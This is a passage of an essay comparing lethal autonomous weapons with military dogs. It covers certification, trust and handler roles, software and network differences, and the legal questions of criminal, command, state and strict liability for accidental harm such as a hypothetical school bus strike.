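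Some of the Air Force's rules for dogs would carry over to autonomous weapons with little change. A dog loses its certification if it goes 30 days without training on every odor it is certified to detect, and it must certify again every year and whenever its handler changes. An army could similarly cancel a weapon's approval after a major software update. A dog's certificate covers only the bases under the commander who granted it, unless another commander reviews the dog's records and accepts the certificate. A weapon's approval could likewise cover only the kinds of terrain where it has been tested. If a dog fails an essential part of its bite training, the squadron commander must forbid its release in writing until it has retrained and passed. A dog that tries to flee from gunfire may not work at all until this has been corrected.

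The rules about the moment of release are much harder to apply to autonomous weapons. A dog does not have to understand surrender, because its handler is close behind and calls it off. A weapon beyond the reach of its operators would have to recognize surrender on its own, or its commanders would have to use it only where nobody was likely to surrender, for instance against missiles. Chen's proposal is therefore most convincing for testing and supervision before an attack.

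*The Robot Dogs of War* (Baker, 2021) compares lethal autonomous weapons with military dogs and mercenaries, and finds that some of the most common ethical objections to the weapons are overstated, misguided or dependent on outside circumstances. The dogs are a good answer to the objection that it is wrong in principle to rely on an agent that is not fully predictable and cannot explain itself, because armies do this every day. They are a weaker answer to the objection that a machine should not choose whom to kill, since a handler usually chooses the person and the dog's bite is not meant to be fatal. Mercenaries do choose whom to kill, but they can understand the law and stand trial, so neither parallel covers an agent that makes that choice and cannot be punished for it.

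### Trust, and soldiers who act as handlers

Soldiers also have to decide when to rely on such a weapon. In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) distinguish two kinds of trust. One depends only on predictability, and it is the only kind a soldier needs to have in a rifle. The other, which soldiers have in each other, comes from understanding a person's values, beliefs and dispositions. It matters in battle because training cannot cover every situation, and a soldier who knows why a comrade acts can expect sensible behavior even in situations that training did not cover.

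In slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks call these "thin" and "thick" trust and argue that autonomous weapons fit neither well. They use "autonomous weapons" to mean machines that can adapt to a changed situation and make their own plans. They expected such machines in the near future. The more freely such a machine adapts, the harder it is to predict. Soldiers are also unlikely to know why it acts as it does, because human notions of belief and desire may not apply to it. Greater autonomy therefore tends to reduce trust.

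They suggest three remedies, which an army could combine. The first is a specialized soldier who works with the weapon as a handler works with an animal. Crootof reports the term "AWS liaison" for this role. The second is to train the weapon with its whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. The third is to change how armies develop and buy such systems so that everyone involved understands them.

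The rules for dogs suggest that a liaison would be useful. Air Force handlers groom, exercise and train their dogs daily, and on a bomb search they note places where a dog showed strong interest but gave no clear alert. This knowledge is so personal that if a handler is killed, the dog cannot quickly work with another without performing much worse. But handlers already understand something of a dog's fear, hunger and excitement, because people feel these too. A liaison would start without any such understanding of a machine-learning program and might learn only its habits, which would again support only thin trust.

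The Air Force normally gives a handler one dog and never more than two, whereas armies want autonomous weapons partly so that a few people can operate many of them. A liaison to 500 identical machines would need to learn only one program, which helps, but could not follow what all 500 were doing.

Trust is different from control. McFarland observes in *Reconciling Trust and Control* that discussions of trust allow for some uncertainty about what a system will do, while legal debates concern whether responsible people can reliably guide it. A liaison adds to control mainly when they have the standing to tell a commander not to use the weapon and the commander listens.

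### Software, hacking and networks

One of the differences that Crootof raises against the animal comparison favors the machine, because an operator can switch a weapon to a semi-autonomous mode. This lets the operator tighten control at will, as long as the radio link works.

A more serious difference is that a weapon's software can be rewritten after the weapon passes its test, while a dog stays much the same from one month to the next. Crootof notes that a weapon can also download what other systems have learned or receive new hardware. Even so, this only means that machines need stricter rules on renewing approval than dogs do.

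Hacking weakens the comparison more. An enemy who breaks into a weapon's software may gain complete control of it, and testing how the weapon behaves by itself can't show what it would do then. Armies will need good computer security to prevent this, and their centuries of experience with animals won't help them with that.

The handler's role is hardest to copy in a network. By 2018 the US Navy could launch up to 30 small drones that flew in formation by communicating with each other. Crootof imagines much larger systems, with sensors spread over a wide area, unmanned vehicles and central "brains". Each part might pass an ordinary legal review, and none might count as an autonomous weapon by itself, although together they would select and attack targets. A dog's certification covers one animal and one handler, and lapses when either changes. A network may gain and lose parts every hour, and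 different units may own them. Certifying one fixed arrangement of parts and forbidding any other would give up much of the flexibility that makes a network attractive.

Malware can also copy itself, so Roff's proposal to limit autonomous weapons in time, distance and space is harder to apply to it than to a drone with a small fuel tank. Some limits are still possible, though. Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, was highly autonomous but had safety features that restricted what it could do. Its makers had to build in those limits before releasing it because no handler could follow it.

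## Who answers for the harm

Crootof asks readers to imagine a war dog that accidentally carries its explosive under a school bus and kills civilians, and an autonomous weapon that mistakes the same bus for an army truck and destroys it. In both cases, everyone involved wanted to hit a military vehicle.

Asking who is responsible for the bus can mean asking whether anybody deserves punishment, whether a state has broken international law, or whether the families will receive any money. The answers can differ, since a state can pay the families even if nobody is guilty, and a court can imprison a soldier without the families getting anything.

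### Trying the dog or the machine

European courts used to put animals on trial. William Ewald, a legal scholar whom Crootof cites, counts more than 200 well-recorded trials between the ninth and nineteenth centuries. One court imprisoned a dog for a year, and several sentenced pigs to death for killing infants. In 1522, some rats accused of destroying barley failed to appear in court, and their advocate successfully argued that they had not received adequate notice.

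Kate Darling, who studies robots at the MIT Media Lab, tells this history as a warning in her book *The New Breed* (2021). She told WIRED that some proposals for dealing with harmful robots come close to repeating it. Their supporters reason that if nobody could foresee the harm, the robot itself must be accountable, perhaps as a legal entity like a corporation. In the Science Friday interview *Why Oxen Were The Original Robots* (2021), she argued for looking to the manufacturer or the trainer instead. She said that people who compare a self-driving car to a horse have a very different sense of who should answer for it than people who picture a science-fiction robot. Marinetto (2021), reviewing *The New Breed*, quotes Darling as blaming "company decisions driven by unbridled corporate capitalism" rather than robots.

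Darling also told Science Friday that ever since the earliest laws on clay tablets, people have found ways to assign responsibility to humans when an ox unexpectedly gores somebody. But under the Babylonian Code of Hammurabi, from about 1750 BC, nobody had a claim if an ox walking down the street gored a man to death. The owner had to pay only if the authorities had warned that the ox was a gorer and the owner had neither dealt with its horns nor restrained it. The victim's family therefore got nothing for an unforeseen goring, which is the closest parallel to the school bus.

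Darling said little about weapons in these interviews. She described Skinner's pigeon-guided bomb as arguably the first autonomous missile system, but added that she was not "particularly a fan of self-guided missile systems". She included war animals among her examples of people using animals for abilities that people lack, and did not use them to argue for arming machines.

Putting an autonomous weapon on trial would be as pointless as trying a war dog. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) notes that international criminal tribunals generally have jurisdiction only over natural persons, and that the usual reasons for punishment, such as deterrence and rehabilitation, fit robots poorly. Software has become far more capable since then, but a convicted program would still have no money to compensate victims' families, and its trial could distract from the people who built and used it.

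### Handlers and operators

A handler or operator, like anyone else, is normally guilty of a war crime only if they acted intentionally or recklessly. The Red Cross commentary on the Additional Protocols describes recklessness as accepting that a result may happen without being certain that it will. Someone who fails to think of the risk is negligent, which is normally not enough for guilt.

The handler's guilt therefore depends on what the handler knew. A handler who releases the dog in a busy street, knowing that it will run under any large vehicle, has accepted the risk to the bus and may be guilty. If the bus appears on a road that the army had closed and checked, the handler is probably not guilty. The same test applies to the operator of the autonomous weapon. In *War Torts*, Crootof counts it as an easy case when someone recklessly uses a weapon in a city even though the weapon cannot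 tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. The hard case is when nobody acted intentionally or recklessly.

The best-known prosecutions of military dog handlers were about deliberate cruelty. In 2006, US courts-martial convicted two Army sergeants, Michael Smith and Santos Cardona, for using dogs to frighten prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Smith was sentenced to 179 days in prison and Cardona to 90 days of hard labor without imprisonment. These cases confirm that soldiers cannot escape guilt by using a dog to do the harm. But the dogs were doing what their handlers wanted, so the courts did not have to decide who is responsible for a dog's mistake.

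A careless handler may still face lesser charges. American military law punishes killing through culpable negligence, and according to *War Torts*, Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for negligent war crimes. These laws narrow the accountability gap, which is widest for people who took every reasonable precaution. It is not obvious that a criminal court should convict those people of anything.

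### Trainers and makers

Crootof argues that designers and manufacturers are criminally liable only to the extent that they willfully contributed to a crime. A trainer who deliberately taught dogs to attack school buses would be guilty, and so would someone who deliberately programmed an autonomous weapon to do so.

Human Rights Watch (2015) calls existing forms of legal accountability "ill suited and inadequate" for fully autonomous weapons. It worries, among other things, that operators, programmers and manufacturers would blame one another and prosecutors could not tell who was responsible. Crootof replies in *War Torts* that courts deal with such questions all the time. This is a good reply when somebody acted willfully, but often nobody did. The weapon's mistake may go back to a contractor's employee who mislabeled a photograph of a bus years earlier. An investigator might find that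 employee, but mislabeling a photograph by accident is not a war crime.

The dog's training is easier to trace, because its trainer and handler usually serve in the same army. This helps establish what went wrong, but it doesn't make an honest mistake in training any more criminal.

### Why command responsibility fits badly

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of crimes their subordinates committed. The prosecution must show that the commander had effective control over the subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the crime, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

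Each of these conditions is hard to meet in the bus cases. A subordinate must have committed a crime, and neither a dog nor a weapon can commit one. Effective control includes the ability to punish, but correcting a dog is not punishing it for a crime, and correcting a program is only repairing it. The commander may also be unable to step in, since the dog may be out of earshot and the machine may act faster than a person can.

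The commander must also have had some warning. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful act would count as a warning about that robot alone or about every robot with the same programming. It seems right to count it as a warning about all of them, because copies of a program share its faults. A commander who heard of the error with the first bus and kept using the weapon near traffic could hardly claim to be surprised by the next one. A commander can infer less about other dogs from one dog's mistake, unless it comes from something they all learned, as seems to have happened with the Soviet dogs that sheltered under Soviet tanks.

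Command responsibility still applies between people. If a handler recklessly sends the dog toward the bus, the handler has committed the crime, and a commander who knew of the plan and allowed it may be guilty too.

Some lawyers want to extend the doctrine to cover autonomous weapons. Geoffrey Corn, for example, proposes "procurement responsibility", under which the officials who acquire a weapon would answer for foreseeable failures in its legal review. Crootof objects that such proposals turn negligence into a war crime, and argues that fatal accidents are so common in war that every commander would be a war criminal and prosecutions would look political. This seems exaggerated, since tribunals already hold commanders to something like a gross negligence standard without convicting all of them. Crootof's stronger objection is that it would be unfair to imprison a commander who could neither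 foresee nor prevent the machine's error.

### Nowrot and Crootof on the dog

Nowrot and Crootof seem to disagree about who is responsible for harm done by a war dog. Nowrot writes that the law attributes an animal's violations to the combatants who deployed it and were responsible for supervising it, as it does with weapons. Crootof writes that it is unclear whether anyone would be responsible, and cites Nowrot as a contrary view.

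They mostly address different questions. Attribution determines whose act something is, but not whether that person is guilty. If a gunner fires a shell at a tank and a hidden defect sends it into a bus, the shot is still the gunner's act, but the gunner has not committed a crime. Nowrot's rule treats the dog like the shell, so a court would examine the handler's conduct and could convict only if it found intent or recklessness.

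The dog's involvement therefore does not excuse the people who sent it, as Nowrot says, although Crootof is right that a court may find none of them guilty. The first point is enough for Nowrot's argument, which was that people would go on answering for animals as they do now, so giving animals the rights of combatants would create no new difficulty in enforcing the law.

Crootof's doubt is less convincing when applied to the state. According to *War Torts*, a state is responsible for what its autonomous weapons do, whether one compares them to weapons or to soldiers. The same reasoning should cover an army's dog, so if destroying the bus breaks international law, it is fairly clear which state must answer for it.

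### What the state owes

A state that breaks international law must make full reparation. It must restore what it can, pay for what it can't restore, and if necessary acknowledge the wrong or apologize.

In practice, states often pay without admitting fault. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, 66 of them children. According to *War Torts*, the ship's Aegis system had labeled the airliner an F-14 fighter, and the crew authorized the system to fire despite data suggesting the plane was no threat. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the families $61.8 million, but it never admitted fault, and the Navy never publicly punished anyone. The system was in a semi-autonomous mode and the crew made the decision to fire, so keeping a human involved does not guarantee that anyone will answer for a mistake.

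Crootof proposes making states strictly liable for the harm their autonomous weapons do, meaning they would have to pay even if nobody intended the harm or was careless. The bus victims' families would have to prove that the state's weapon caused the harm, but not that somebody had programmed or used it carelessly, which would be nearly impossible. Crootof calls such wrongs "war torts". A tort is a wrong for which the law requires compensation rather than punishment.

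Crootof doubts that the comparison with war animals can supply international rules for autonomous weapons, but uses the domestic law of dangerous animals as one model for the proposed solution. Under that law, owners of animals with dangerous propensities may have to pay for harm however careful they were.

Strict liability gives states a reason to use a dangerous weapon less often as well as more carefully. Suppose each use of a weapon carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of destroying a bus even when the army takes every precaution, and compensation would be $10 million. The expected cost is $1,000 per use. A careful army that was liable only for negligence would pay nothing and could ignore this cost. Under strict liability, it would have a reason to skip any attack worth less than $1,000 to it. But many guided weapons cost far more than $1,000 each, so the deterrent would be weak unless errors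 were common or compensation very high. Compensating the victims' families is a more convincing reason for strict liability.

The 2016 proposal covers serious violations of humanitarian law, but an accidental attack on a bus may not be a violation if the army was aiming at a military target and took all feasible precautions. In a second article, also called *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) points out that nobody is liable under existing law for lawful but unintended harm, and proposes that states should pay for civilian harm from lawful acts as well as unlawful ones. This version would help the families whether a dog or a machine had destroyed the bus.

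Human Rights Watch argues that punishment gives victims the satisfaction of knowing a guilty party was condemned. Compensation under strict liability cannot provide this, but in the hard case there is nobody guilty of a war crime to condemn.

### Owners' liability in peacetime

A similar debate about civilian robots has drawn more directly on animals. Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu proposed in 2009 that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for supervising it negligently, as the owner of a domesticated animal is. If a horse breaks loose and wrecks a market, the owner can't escape a claim by saying the horse acted on its own. A 2010 revision distinguished safe robots from dangerous ones and suggested governments might ban or restrict the dangerous ones, as some do with dangerous dogs.

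This distinction does not help much in sorting weapons, because all of them are dangerous by design. The negligence rule would do little for the bus victims' families either, because they would again have to prove that somebody had been careless, which strict liability is meant to make unnecessary.

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argued in 2018 that the comparison with animals is misleading. An animal's owner trains a creature that already exists, whereas people create the whole robot, building its circuits, writing its software and setting up its learning. Johnson and Verdicchio agree that manufacturers should be liable, but because robots are somewhat unpredictable products, not because they resemble animals. An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also rejects comparing machines to dogs in discussions of moral responsibility, because machines come directly from human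 intervention.

The philosopher John Danaher defends the comparison in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are robots like animals?* (2019). He argues that people have shaped domesticated animals too, through generations of breeding, and that robot designers also start from parts and methods they did not invent. He also doubts that designers understand their robots completely, because they work in teams, reuse other people's components and sometimes rely on software that nobody can fully interpret. In any case, knowing how something works does not make a person responsible for it. For example, biologists have mapped the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but they are not responsible for its behavior.

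Danaher is right about knowledge, particularly for programs that learn from examples. But as Johnson and Verdicchio point out, a machine has a manufacturer who may have been able to design out the fault, and nobody has quite that role for a dog. This difference matters for the school bus because the manufacturer would be a possible defendant under product liability, but not under the law of animals.

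The neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to electrodes in its brain. The law could require dog owners to fit similar devices, but Danaher suspects that most people would find this cruel. How much control people expect an owner to have therefore depends partly on what they think the animal deserves. Few people would find it cruel to fit today's weapons with a shutdown device, so an army that fields a machine without one has less excuse than a handler whose dog ignores a call. The device would not help, though, if the machine struck before anyone noticed the bus.

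### Can these rules carry over to war?

Peacetime liability depends on institutions that war victims usually lack. The stallholder whose market the horse wrecked can sue the owner in a local court. The bus victims' families would have to seek money from a foreign army, perhaps while it was still fighting in their country, and Crootof notes that international law offers them no individual remedy. The philosopher Peter Asaro told the Future of Life Institute that "you don't really have liability in war", although the US military could sue a supplier for a bad product. That lawsuit would compensate the military, not the families. American defense contractors are also usually protected from lawsuits when their robots accidentally injure a soldier.

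Peacetime law can also treat any injury as something that should not have happened, but the law of war permits some expected civilian deaths. Extending owners' liability to war would therefore require compensation for harm that the law now allows, and states would have to agree to this.

Crootof sees some signs that states might accept liability for war torts. The United States has had a law for compensating foreigners for damage caused by its forces since 1918, and it paid about $32 million to civilians and their families in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2001 and early 2007. Crootof suspects that states object more to accepting moral blame than to paying, and hopes that a clear distinction between war torts and war crimes would make payment easier to accept. However, many of the US payments were voluntary, and a government that accepted a rule letting victims demand compensation would lose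 much of its control over when and how much it pays.
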